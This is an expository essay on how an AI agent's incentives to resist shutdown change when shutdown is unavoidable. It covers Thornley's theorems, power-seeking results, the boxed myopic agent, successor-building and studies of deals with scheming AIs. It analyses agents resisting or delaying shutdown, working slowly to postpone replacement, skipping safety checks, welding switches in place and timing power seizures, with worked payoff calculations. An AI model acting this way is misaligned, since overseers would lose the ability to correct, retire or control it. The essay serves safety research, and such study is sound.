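# How an agent's incentives change when shutdown cannot be avoided

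## What it means for shutdown to be avoidable or unavoidable

An artificial agent is a system that chooses actions to reach a goal. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) treats the problem as the engineering task of building an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. For example, a robot might have the goal of bringing coffee to the people in an office. Its off switch is in a side room, and its owner may use it at noon. If the robot could lock the side room, it would have some reason to do so, since it can't bring coffee when it is off. But if the owner has a spare key, and nothing else the robot could do would affect whether it is shut down, does it still have a reason to act against the shutdown? If not, what does it do with the rest of the morning?

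Shutdown means the agent permanently stops acting. A robot that turns off at night and comes back on at eight has only paused, so it has much less to lose.

### The ordinary argument for resisting

The usual argument that agents will resist shutdown assumes very little about their psychology. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk, uses the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play any more games once someone turns it off, so it places very low value on any action that lets this happen and will act to prevent it. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) generalises this argument. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists, so it has an instrumental reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats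 co-author Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Some language models do act against their own shutdown or replacement in tests. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports such behaviour in 26.4% of episodes across 15 models, though it is harder to establish why the models do it.

The argument has gaps. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have many goals. Staying on might help with the coffee but conflict with another goal, such as respecting what people want, so whether the agent prefers to stay on depends on how it weighs the two. The argument also skips a step between wanting to continue and resisting shutdown. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a system that favours its own continuation still needs available actions that can affect the interruption. Shutdown is unavoidable when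 the agent has no such actions, even if it prefers to continue.

### Thornley's model of the button

Thornley's model separates the agent's preference from its actions. A Shutdown-Influencing State is a moment at which the agent has three options. It can leave the shutdown button alone, in which case people press it with probability g. It can try to prevent the pressing, which lowers the probability to f, or try to cause it, which raises the probability to h. If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down at once. Otherwise, it carries on. The three actions change only the probabilities of these two outcomes, and those probabilities are the agent's own beliefs.

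By Thornley's First Theorem, an agent that prefers continuing to operate over shutting down will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, and an agent that prefers shutting down will reliably try to get it pressed.

The theorem covers any agent that meets six conditions, most of which sound innocuous:

- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
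- Its preferences are transitive.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button.
- It doesn't care how probability is divided among prospects it is indifferent between.
- If it prefers one prospect to another, it prefers a higher chance of the better one.

The last condition matters most, because trying to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed just moves probability from "off" to "running". None of this requires the agent to be an expected-utility maximiser.

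Thorstad objects that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to shut down. He adds an earlier step at which a person may make the request. Because the request is evidence, an agent that receives it should raise its estimate of the chance that continuing to run will end badly, and it may then prefer to be off. Thorstad compares this to a dog that wants to eat something it has found on a walk but prefers to drop it once its owner tells it to. The objection seems right as far as it goes, but it does not refute the theorem, which takes the agent's preference as given, because Thorstad is arguing about where that preference comes from. Unavoidable shutdown is puzzling only for an agent that would still rather run after hearing the request.

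### How much resisting is worth

Let U be the value, measured by the agent's own goal, of the prospect in which it keeps running, and P the value of the prospect in which it shuts down. Let C be the value it loses by trying to manipulate the shutdown button. Thornley leaves C out of his First Theorem, but notes that such attempts will usually take time, energy and computation that the agent could have used to pursue its goal.

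Leaving the button alone is worth

gP + (1 − g)U

and trying to prevent the pressing is worth

fP + (1 − f)U − C.

Subtract the first from the second, and the gain from resisting is

(g − f)(U − P) − C.

The difference g − f is the agent's leverage: how far its action changes the probability of shutdown. The difference U − P is what it stands to lose by going off. (The formula assumes more than the theorem does. The theorem only needs the agent to rank its prospects, while the formula needs it to put a number on each and weigh them by probability.)

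Suppose the coffee robot expects to bring 20 more cups if it is still on after noon, and none if it is off. The owner will throw the switch with probability 0.5. Locking the side room would cut that to 0.1, but finding the key would take time in which the robot could have brought 3 cups this morning. Leaving the switch alone gives an expected 10 cups. Locking the room gives 18 minus the 3 lost, or 15, so the robot gains 5 by resisting. The formula gives the same answer, 0.4 × 20 − 3 = 5. The robot would lock the room as long as finding the key meant giving up fewer than 8 cups.

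If the owner has a spare key, locking the room doesn't make shutdown any less likely, so f rises to 0.5 and equals g. The gain from locking it is 0 × 20 − 3, a loss of 3 cups. The loss would be the same for a robot with 20,000 cups ahead of it, because those would also be multiplied by zero. Thornley's theorem doesn't cover this robot, because his definition requires f to be strictly below g.

A shutdown is unavoidable when no action available to the agent can lower its probability, whatever that probability is. In the example above, the owner throws the switch only half the time, but the shutdown is still unavoidable because the agent can't lower that chance. An agent that can lower its chance of shutdown from 99% to 59% has as much leverage as the robot with the lock. Thornley's example of a system with no leverage is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. It can't stop people from shutting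 it down and has no information that they could, so whether it shuts down depends only on what they want.

A special case of the formula turns up in *The Off-Switch Game*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues briefly consider a robot that treats the person at the switch as a coin toss: she lets its plan go ahead with some fixed probability q, whether or not the plan is any good. If the plan is worth U, waiting for her is worth qU and bypassing her is worth the full U, so the robot gains (1 − q)U by getting around the switch. That is the formula with g equal to 1 − q and with f, P and C all at zero. (Their main result concerns a robot that learns from her decision whether the plan was good, and such a robot can have a reason to leave the switch alone.)

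Avoidability can also be described without numbers, using a causal influence diagram. The diagram shows an agent's decision, the things that decision might affect and the agent's utility as nodes, with arrows running from causes to effects. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use such diagrams to find instrumental control incentives, which exist when an agent can influence its utility through a particular variable. An earlier paper, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), proves that a diagram is compatible with an incentive to control a variable if and only if a directed path runs from the decision, through that variable, to utility. If every path from the robot's choices to the off switch is removed, the robot can have no incentive to control the switch's position, however much it would lose by being shut down. The test covers only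 one variable at a time, though, and removing those paths leaves in place any that reach the coffee by another route.

The other factor, U − P, can be small even when the agent has plenty of leverage. Bostrom observes that software agents can make exact duplicates of themselves, so they may care little about keeping one particular copy running. Suppose a second robot would take over and bring 15 of the 20 cups. Then U − P is only 5, and locking the room yields 0.4 × 5 − 3, a loss of 1 cup. Thornley targets this factor by proposing to train agents that have no preference between a shorter run and a longer one (Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST).

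### Four situations that look alike

People use "unavoidable" to describe several different situations, partly because they don't specify a date. The probabilities g and f have to refer to shutdown by a particular time. An agent can have no influence over whether it ever shuts down but a lot over whether it shuts down this week.

In the simplest case, shutdown is certain to come at a fixed date. The power to the office goes off at noon on Friday, and nothing the robot does can change the time, so its leverage is zero for every date. Real systems have published end dates too. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's list of models and services it is withdrawing from developers, gives 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-1106.

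More often, shutdown is certain but its date can change. If the robot brings 20 cups a day and can put off its scrapping by three days, the delay is worth 60 cups minus whatever the robot gives up to get it. Delaying a shutdown counts as resistance, as do preventing one and getting someone to reverse one afterwards. Published shutdown dates for real models can usually change. The notice terms in OpenAI's *Deprecations* let the company retire a model sooner if safety or compliance concerns require it, and some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date. When OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would be retired from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, it recounted that it had withdrawn the model around the release of GPT-5, then brought it back because some paying users asked for more time. If user feedback can delay a retirement by months,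 as it did here, a persuasive enough system might also be able to influence the date.

Shutdown can be almost certain in the long run and still be avoidable. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an agent that people shut down with a fixed probability p at every step. Its chance of still running after t steps is (1 − p)^t. At 1% per step, that is about 37% after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500. But the agent can also take an action that permanently removes the risk, in exchange for a one-off loss of reward C. The model assumes that this action always succeeds, which favors the agent. Suppose the agent earns a reward r per step, and future rewards are discounted by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. Living with the risk is then worth r / (1 − γ(1 − p)), and removing it at once is worth γr / (1 − γ) −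 C. With γ at 0.99 and p at 0.01, those come to about 50r and 99r − C, so the agent does better by removing the 1% risk as long as C is less than about 49 steps' worth of reward.

Without the extra action, the same 1% risk is unavoidable. It then only shortens the agent's horizon, the stretch of future that affects its present choices, because each step multiplies future rewards by γ(1 − p) instead of γ.

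Finally, an agent may believe that a shutdown is unavoidable when it isn't. For example, the robot may never have noticed that the side room has a working lock. Since the probabilities in Thornley's model are the agent's beliefs, this robot sets g equal to f and leaves the switch alone until it finds the lock. Conversely, a robot that doesn't know about the spare key will waste 3 cups' worth of time locking the door. An agent's beliefs determine whether it tries to resist, but not whether it succeeds. Behaviour is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent can prevent shutdown, because a robot that never touches the lock may have no way to stop its owner or may not have looked for one.

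Suppose an agent would rather keep running but correctly believes that it can't lower the probability of its shutdown. On one view, it has no incentive to resist, because resisting wouldn't make shutdown less likely. On another, it still has an incentive to influence other things, such as the date of the shutdown or whether a successor will pursue the same goal afterward. On a third view, the agent becomes more dangerous, because people can no longer restrain it by threatening a shutdown that is coming anyway.

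## The view that unavoidable shutdown removes the reason to resist

On the simplest view, an agent with no leverage has no reason to resist, because the attempt lowers its utility by C and gains it nothing. The view is attractive because it requires little of the people in charge. They don't have to know the agent's goal or how much it expects to achieve by continuing to run, because both affect the gain from resisting only through U − P, which drops out when leverage is zero. They also don't have to teach the agent to respect their wishes. A robot that cares only about coffee would leave the switch alone because it can't prevent the shutdown, just as it can't stop the clock from reaching noon.

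The argument requires C to be above zero. If C is zero, an agent without leverage is indifferent and might resist or comply. C is rarely zero, since almost any attempt to resist takes time that the agent could have spent on its goal. The argument also covers only instrumental incentives. If training has left an agent with a habit of resisting, the habit may persist even where resisting achieves nothing.

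*Human Control* (2023) defines a shutdown problem by a causal chain in which an early decision of the agent affects a person, the person affects the agent's later decision whether to obey, that decision affects whether the system shuts down, and the shutdown affects utility. When the power to the whole office fails at noon, neither of the robot's decisions affects the shutdown, so the chain is broken. The definition counts a system as shut down only if its subagents have stopped too, so a power failure that left a helper program running elsewhere wouldn't count as a shutdown.

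### The same risk with and without leverage

In Saklakov's model, the agent's incentive to resist depends heavily on its leverage. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 1% risk of shutdown at each step and a reward of r per step, complying is worth about 50.25r and removing the risk is worth 99r − C, so the agent does better by resisting whenever C is below 48.75r. The 99r reflects that the agent earns nothing during the step it spends on the attempt. Saklakov notes that waiting doesn't help, because an agent that would gain by removing the risk later would gain more by removing it now.

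Suppose instead that the action does not change the risk. This case extends the model and does not appear in Saklakov's paper. The agent still loses C and the reward for the step it spends on the attempt. From the next step on, it earns r under the same 1% risk, as it would have without the attempt. Its total is 49.25r − C, compared with 50.25r for complying, so the attempt leaves it worse off by C + r.

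The table gives the result for this agent and for two less patient ones that Saklakov also considers. The last column is the extension.

| Discount factor | Risk per step | Value of complying | Value of removing the risk | Highest C worth paying | Gain if the action doesn't change the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 50.25r | 99r − C | 48.75r | −(C + r) |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 5.26r | 9r − C | 3.74r | −(C + r) |
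| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.33r | r − C | none | −(C + r) |

With leverage, an agent's patience strongly affects whether resisting is worthwhile. The agent in the bottom row wouldn't remove a 50% risk even if it lost only one step's reward by doing so, because it cares too little about later rewards. Against a 1% risk, the same attempt is worthwhile only for an agent whose discount factor is above about 0.91. Without leverage, all three agents lose the same amount.

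Saklakov also argues that people and a powerful AI system can coexist stably only if the system would be worse off confronting them. He proposes to achieve this mainly by aligning the system's values with theirs, which he represents with a very large C. He also mentions controls so extensive that the system knows confrontation would fail. In the extension, such controls make the gain from confrontation negative even when C is zero, so they would work on a system with no scruples.

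Shutdown would have to be very hard to avoid to remove the reason to resist. If an attempt to avoid it works with probability s, the gain is (49.75s − 1)r − C. When C is zero, a success rate of just over 2% makes the attempt worthwhile, and an agent could probably never rule out a chance that small.

### Less time for slow plans

An unavoidable shutdown also affects how the agent uses the time it has. A constant risk of shutdown shortens its horizon. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives the time scale for a discount factor γ as 1 / (1 − γ) steps, so a discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to 100 steps. Adding Saklakov's 1% risk at each step cuts this to about 50.

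A shorter horizon rules out preparations that take too long to make up for the work they delay. Suppose the coffee robot brings 5 cups an hour and has n hours left. It could spend k hours building a bigger tray, bringing no coffee in the meantime, and then bring 10 cups an hour. It would bring 5n cups without the tray and 10(n − k) with it, so building the tray increases the total only if n is more than 2k. With four hours left, a tray that takes one hour to build raises the total from 20 cups to 30, while one that takes three hours lowers it to 10.

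The threshold depends on the size of the improvement. An improvement that takes k steps and multiplies output by m is worth making only if the number of steps left, n, exceeds km / (m − 1). A tenfold improvement is therefore worth making if slightly more time is left than it takes, while a 10% improvement needs more than eleven times as long. A constant risk of shutdown has a similar effect to a deadline. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 and no risk of shutdown would stop producing for up to 68 steps to double its output afterwards, but for at most 34 under an unavoidable 1% risk per step.

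A deadline discourages an agent from gathering resources slowly, which is how many people imagine a machine becoming powerful. It discourages quick gains much less. If a robot can double its output by spending five minutes taking a trolley from the office next door, it has a reason to do so until ten minutes before the power goes off, whether or not the neighbours need the trolley.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a short-horizon agent designed to produce a similar effect. The agent runs indefinitely but plans only N steps ahead, so it never develops new capabilities that would take more than N steps to become worthwhile. This makes its reward function easier to write, because a mistake about events in the far future has no immediate consequences for safety. But unlike an agent with a fixed deadline, which has less to plan for at every step, this agent always has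 N steps ahead of it, and it has a reason to resist any avoidable shutdown that would fall within them.

### Patient agents

Patience also makes agents willing to make sacrifices to stay on when they can influence whether they are shut down. Thornley's Third Theorem concerns agents that will, in at least some cases, accept less now for more later. Besides conditions from the First Theorem, it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that, given any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Such an agent will sometimes give up utility at an early step to prevent or cause a shutdown at a later one, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up.

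Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. Suppose it would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, which is a modest requirement for a useful agent. Suppose also that it is indifferent to an extra step in which it finds nothing. Then it prefers finding nothing at the first step and 101 facts at the second to finding 50 facts at the first and then shutting down, so it would give up those 50 facts to be running at the second step.

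This weakens the hope that agents will leave a shutdown button alone because of what they would lose by tampering with it. Making them less patient would help, but Thornley argues that it would also make them less useful. An unavoidable shutdown removes this trade-off, at least until the deadline. The fact-finding agent still prefers the prospect with 101 facts, but no action leads to it, and giving up the first 50 would leave the agent with none. The agent can therefore be as patient as its owner likes about everything that happens before the shutdown, but it is no use for work that takes longer.

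### Keeping options open until the end

The most general results about shutdown concern agents that keep their options open. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) study agents in a Markov decision process, a model with states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for being in each state. To find what different goals have in common, they take an assignment of rewards to states and shuffle it in every possible way. One action "tends to be optimal" over another if it is best under at least as many of the shuffled assignments as the other is.

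If an agent can go left or right, and the right branch contains a copy of everything on the left plus more, then going right tends to be optimal, whatever the discount rate. This is because any assignment of rewards that favours going left can be turned into one that favours going right by swapping the rewards on the left with those of the copy. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that must settle in one particular state can expect 1/2 per step, while an agent that can choose the better of two can expect 2/3.

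Turner and colleagues treat shutdown as a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. In Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost is stuck at "game over", while a player who avoids it can still reach thousands of long-run patterns of play. Turner and colleagues prove that, for agents that maximise average reward over unlimited time, ending up in any one inescapable state tends not to be optimal, so these agents tend to avoid shutdown where they can.

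If every path leads to the same terminal state at the same time, that last result no longer applies. A finite stretch of activity makes no difference to an average over unlimited time, so every course of action has the same average reward. The result about forks survives, because it holds at every discount rate. A robot with three hours left still tends to do better in the corridor with more offices. But its options are worth less as the deadline approaches. With one move left, it simply goes wherever the next reward is highest, and it makes no difference what lies beyond. Turner and colleagues observe the same thing at a discount factor of zero: if the rewards are independent draws from one distribution, both branches of the fork are equally likely to be best. (All this assumes a single terminal state. If the robot can leave the office in different conditions, and its goal covers what happens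 there afterwards, it has a reason to keep those options open too.)

It is unclear how much these theorems reveal about real agents. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent pursues the goal it has, whatever it would do under a shuffled version of that goal. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that going there tends to be optimal. Either the shutdown problem has a very easy solution, or an agent would treat Dreamland much like being shut down, in which case counting states is little help in predicting whether it would avoid shutdown. The example makes it hard to treat the theorem as a prediction of how agents will behave.

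*The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses work by the philosopher Gallow on agents with randomly selected desires. Gallow finds a bias towards choices that leave more choices later, but none towards survival, and concludes that the odds of an agent acting to promote its own survival are no better than even. If he is right, many agents had no reason to resist shutdown in the first place, and making it unavoidable doesn't remove their bias towards keeping options open. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes a more favourable view of the theorems but argues that they are more likely to predict behaviour when agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that can't delay a power failure doesn't have that chance.

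### Goals that agents pick up in training

Real agents are rarely optimal, and nobody assigns their goals by shuffling. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) address the first problem by extending the argument to many other ways of making decisions, as long as the decision-maker is retargetable, meaning that a change to its goal can change its choice.

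In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) add training to the analysis. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin at the end of each level. The agent might learn to seek either the coin or the end of the level, since both goals fit everything that happened in training. Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits. They then place the agent in an unfamiliar situation where one action shuts it down and the others let it continue.

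Suppose shutting down is best under one of these goals, and we swap the reward for the shutdown state with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. In this model, the agent collects the shutdown state's reward only once but collects the other state's reward at every visit. After the swap, it does better by carrying on, as long as its discounted future visits add up to more than one. If there are n such states, at least n out of every n + 1 goals favour avoiding shutdown, so with nine such states, at least 90% of goals do.

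Whether the swap guarantees that the agent will prefer to carry on depends on the discount factor. If the agent first reaches a state on its tenth step and can then stay there forever, its discounted visits to that state add up to about 3.9 at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.5, they add up to about 0.004, and the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee covers more states as the discount factor approaches 1, so the share of goals that favour avoiding shutdown rises.

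The proof requires states that the agent is certain it can keep returning to. No such states exist if every run must end, so the theorem doesn't apply to an agent whose shutdown is unavoidable. But the swap requires only more than one discounted visit, which a hundred steps can easily provide. Under most of these goals, an agent with a hundred steps left would still turn down an offer to shut down immediately, even though it has no reason to fight the deadline.

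Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions, including a high discount factor, rewards that are never negative, and a new situation from which the agent can't return to anything it saw in training. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad disputes the assumption that all goals that fit the training are equally likely. Someone who has never seen an unattended albino snake still knows not to steal it, because they know about theft. Thorstad argues that current models also apply what they have learned to new cases, and might do so with requests to shut down. This is a good reason to doubt that most trained agents would resist, but it doesn't affect the argument that an agent has no reason to resist a shutdown it can't influence, which holds whatever goal the agent has learned.

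### The boxed myopic agent

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) design an agent based on a version of this view. The agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The room has one door, and no information can leave while the door is closed.

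The agent works in episodes and chooses its actions to maximise its reward in the current episode only. When someone presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent receives a reward of 0 for each remaining step. Even if nobody presses the button, a time limit ends the episode. The next episode starts only when an operator begins it, and the door then locks again. Because the agent gives no weight to later episodes, the end of an episode affects its choices as a shutdown would, even though the computer will run again.

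Suppose the agent could persuade the operator to send it money or seize a power station on its behalf. The operator would have to leave the room to do either. By then the episode would be over and every reward the agent cares about would be fixed, so the plan would gain it nothing. Cohen and colleagues argue that even an omniscient agent that knew exactly how to take over the world would therefore carry on with its task.

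The agent may still care when the door opens. If it expects a reward of 0.8 per step and has 50 steps left, it loses 40 in expected reward if the operator leaves now. It therefore has a reason to keep the operator in the room until the time limit, using whatever influence it has over them. Cohen and colleagues accept that it may seek power inside the box. They also warn that it has a reason to give convincing answers, which will be correct only as far as the operator can tell. They regard this kind of deception as a failure that people can correct by trial and error, because it doesn't reach outside the room.

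A more serious difficulty is that the agent has to learn how the world works, and it could learn something slightly wrong. It might come to believe that its reward is whatever number is stored in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this belief fits the agent's experience as well as the correct one does. The agent could then hope to trick the operator into starting a process in the outside world that would later tamper with the memory. Influence over the outside world would therefore look useful to the agent, even though it isn't.

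The remedy is to make the agent favour models of the world that need little memory to run during an episode. A model in which outside events affect the current episode's rewards has to track those events as they happen, while a model in which the outside world is frozen until the door opens doesn't have to compute them until the episode is over. Cohen and colleagues multiply a model's initial weight by a factor β, between 0 and 1, for every extra cell of memory it uses within an episode, so a smaller β means a heavier penalty.

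The proof that this works assumes that nothing leaks out of the room and nobody tampers with the computer. It also needs two substantial assumptions. The first is that the agent starts with a set of models that includes true models of both its environment and the human mentor whose choices it sometimes follows in order to learn. This requires so many models that nobody could run the agent in practice. The second is that any sufficiently accurate model of the dangerous kind uses more memory than the true one. The evidence for this is thin, and comes from a public leaderboard for reinforcement learning, where the better-performing agents use more memory in larger environments.

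Given these assumptions, the probability that the agent eventually settles for good on harmless models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the agent will eventually earn at least as much reward as its mentor would, so safety doesn't make it useless. But the theorem sets no time limit and doesn't rule out dangerous beliefs early on. A later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), gives only an informal argument about that early period. The agent will have no ambitions outside the room as long as it believes that it will get no more reward once the door opens, and Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn this early.

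## The view that the agent's efforts shift to the date and to what outlasts it

Cohen and colleagues could ignore what happens after the door opens because they designed an agent that gives it no weight. But many goals extend past the agent's own end. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) considers a model that has five minutes to work on a maths problem but may care whether anyone solves it later. If the model thinks its own chances are poor, it might spend the time writing a letter that urges the world to solve the problem within the next century. It would then be doing something nobody asked for, even though it made no attempt to get more time and the time limit worked as intended.

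An agent that cannot avoid shutdown cannot pursue its goal by keeping itself running, but it still has the goal and any other means of pursuing it.

### Whose output counts

Whether an agent has reason to care about what happens after its shutdown depends on what its goal counts. Carlsmith distinguishes a model that cares that "I" solve the maths problem from one that only cares that somebody does. Suppose an agent has 10 steps left and can make 1 unit of something at each step, or spend 3 of the steps building a successor that makes half a unit a step for 100 steps. If the goal counts every unit, building the successor yields 7 + 50 = 57 units, compared with 10 if the agent works to the end. If the goal counts only the agent's own units, building the successor reduces the total from 10 to 7, so the agent has no reason to do it.

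An agent that values later units as much as earlier ones would build the successor even if it expected the successor to fail, because a 6% chance of 50 units is enough to make up for the 3 units the agent loses. The decision depends more on how much the agent values later units than on the successor's chance of success. If the agent builds the successor in its last three steps, and the successor starts work only after the agent has stopped, building is worthwhile when the agent's discount factor is above about 0.87.

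The previous section argued that an unavoidable 1% risk of shutdown at each step cuts an agent's horizon from 100 steps to about 50. This holds only if the agent gets nothing once it is off. If its goal includes what others do later, the risk of shutdown doesn't reduce the value of their work, and the horizon for that work is still 100 steps.

It is less clear that the agent's efforts "shift". The successor in the example adds 50 units whether or not the agent shuts down, so an agent that expected to run forever would build it too. Shutdown creates a new reason to build only when the agent and its successor would do the same work. If an office drinks 20 cups of coffee a day and one robot can bring them all, a second robot adds nothing while the first is running. If the first robot is certain to be scrapped, every cup the second brings after that is a gain. An unavoidable shutdown also frees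 up time, since a robot that would have spent the morning looking for the key to the side room can do something else instead.

The table extends the example to other things the agent could do. The assumptions are that 3 steps of effort can delay shutdown by 5 steps, that checking slows the agent's work, and that mistakes don't reduce the count.

| What the agent does | Units it makes itself | All units |
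|---|---|---|
| Works to the end | 10 | 10 |
| Stops checking its work and speeds up by a quarter | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Spends 3 steps getting a 5-step delay | 12 | 12 |
| Spends 3 steps on instructions that let other people make 20 units | 7 | 27 |
| Spends 3 steps building the successor | 7 | 57 |
| Gets the delay and builds the successor | 9 | 59 |

An agent that counts only its own units has a reason to delay the shutdown and to work faster before it. An agent that counts every unit also has a reason to leave things behind. Other people's goals can give the first agent that reason too. If someone who wants the successor offers to double the agent's output for its last 7 steps in return for building it, the agent makes 14 units instead of 10 by accepting.

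### Which kind of goal training produces

Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that AI systems will usually have goals about their own activity. A training process that rewarded a system whenever anyone made a paper clip would teach it very little, so developers reward it for the paper clips it makes itself. The goals it learns will probably refer to itself too. Such a system would gain nothing from making an exact copy of itself, because the copy would want to make its own paper clips and would compete for the same metal.

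The premise is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. If the system was the only one making paper clips in training, it would have earned the same rewards whether its goal was to make paper clips itself or for there to be more paper clips. The two goals lead to different behavior only when the system gets a chance to have something else make paper clips.

Developers could create such chances deliberately. Carlsmith points out that training would penalise the letter-writing model, since the model wouldn't have solved the problem. Developers can also offer a model less of what it wants now in exchange for more after the training episode, and train it not to accept. This works best before the model understands that it is in training, because after that it might turn down the offer so that its goal survives.

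Time limits learned in training may also generalize badly. A model might learn to finish a job within 100 clicks or keystrokes, and it is unclear how that limit translates into days or years. Carlsmith thinks this uncertainty makes goals that outlast the episode more likely.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested how a model's choices depend on what it takes itself to be. They fine-tuned five open-weight models on short dialogues about what "I" refers to. Separate versions of each model were trained to identify as their goal, their weights, their preferences, their model family or the process running at that moment. The dialogues covered what would count as the model's end but included no statements of wishes or intentions.

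Hao and Ho then proposed to shut each model down, delete its parameters and give its work to an identical deployment elsewhere. The original models approved 47% of the time. Models that identified with their goal approved 95% of the time, and those that identified with the running process approved 11% of the time.

In another scenario, the model had developed a more capable successor and would retire once the successor was in use. It could train the successor to follow the operator, to give priority to instructions from the retiring model, or to be the retiring model's continuation. The original models chose the operator 96% of the time. Models that identified with their goal, family or preferences chose continuation in 43% to 48% of responses, compared with about 10% for those that identified with their weights or the running process. The models that identified with their goal accepted their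 own shutdown most readily, but they also often chose to train the successor as their continuation, which a test of shutdown acceptance alone would have missed.

The models chose between labelled options in hypothetical situations, and none had tools or access to a real successor. Some of the tendency was also there before the fine-tuning. When Hao and Ho told models that no backup would remain and asked what to build into the successor, the goal-identified models chose to keep their own goal 98% of the time. But the original models, which were asked about preferences instead, chose to keep theirs just as often.

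### Delay

Either kind of goal can give an agent a reason to postpone a shutdown whose date can move. Delay matters more to an agent that counts only its own output, because nothing that happens after the shutdown counts toward its goal.

A system that helps to develop its own replacement could delay its retirement by working slowly. Salib argues that a system able to recognise the danger of a more capable successor with different goals would rather not build one until it knew how to give it the right goals, though he accepts that it might gladly give way to a replacement perfectly aligned with its priorities. The essay *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* makes a similar argument. Some systems might speed up the work because they see their successors as a good proxy for their own goals and values, but the essay argues that this would be a mistake until alignment is robust,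 unless they value acceleration for its own sake. A goal about the world can therefore lead an agent to delay or hasten its replacement, depending on whether it trusts the replacement to pursue that goal.

### Haste and irreversible steps

If the date can't move, the agent can still change how fast it works. Suppose a job takes 8 steps and checking it takes another 4. An agent with 20 steps left can do both, but one with 10 can finish the job only by skipping the check. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, describe this choice between failing at a task and skipping safety checks as one source of pressure on language-model agents. They gave agents rules that conflicted with the task, such as a ban on flights when a trip could meet its deadline only by air. Where no acceptable plan existed, the agent should have refused and explained why. They report that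 agents under this kind of pressure sacrificed safety to complete the task, and that better reasoning made this worse because the models used it to justify breaking the rules.

These deadlines were for the task, and the agents weren't facing shutdown. Longer runs can also make agents careless. In a preliminary test by Jiang and Tang, agents that ran for more than 50 steps, instead of the usual 10 to 20, followed fewer of their instructions.

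A deadline can hurry an agent only if the agent keeps track of time. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) reports that language models negotiating under a time limit often failed to adapt when they were told the limit only once. The same model could reach agreement when the limit was a number of turns, or when it was reminded at every turn that time was short. The reminder worked better than a countdown in seconds. The models could work to a deadline, but they apparently didn't keep track of how much time was left.

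An agent with goals about the world also has a reason to prefer irreversible steps. Unlike an agent that expects to keep running, it can't try something, see how it goes and correct it later. It also can't defend what it has done, so it has more reason to choose changes that people will find hard to undo. Suppose the coffee robot wants the office to have coffee after it is gone. It could leave a note asking the staff to keep the machine on, but welding the machine's switch in place would be harder to undo than throwing away a note.

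An agent may also have reason to hurry when it doesn't know the date. *Can the AI afford to wait* considers an AI that wants to seize power but may first be retrained with a different goal or abandoned for a newer model. Waiting improves the AI's chances of success but gives its developers more time to change or replace it. For example, suppose an attempt would have a 2% chance of succeeding now and a 3% chance in a month, but there is a 40% chance that the developers replace the AI before then. Waiting lowers its overall chance of success to 1.8%, so it does better to act now.

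The answer changes if the replacement has a similar goal. If the replacement would be equally likely to succeed, and its success would be worth half as much to the first AI, then waiting is worth as much as a 2.4% chance of success, and the urgency disappears. The essay presents such predictions as tentative because they depend on how the AI reasons about changes to its own goals, which even a capable system might do badly.

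### When a successor is worth having

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, by Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, centers on the same uncertainty about successors. It considers an AI that secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend but has little chance of seizing power itself. Such an AI should expect more capable systems to replace it. To keep much influence over the future, it needs a successor to gain power, or at least to put a later system on track to do so, and whichever system gains power must be willing to further the first AI's goals.

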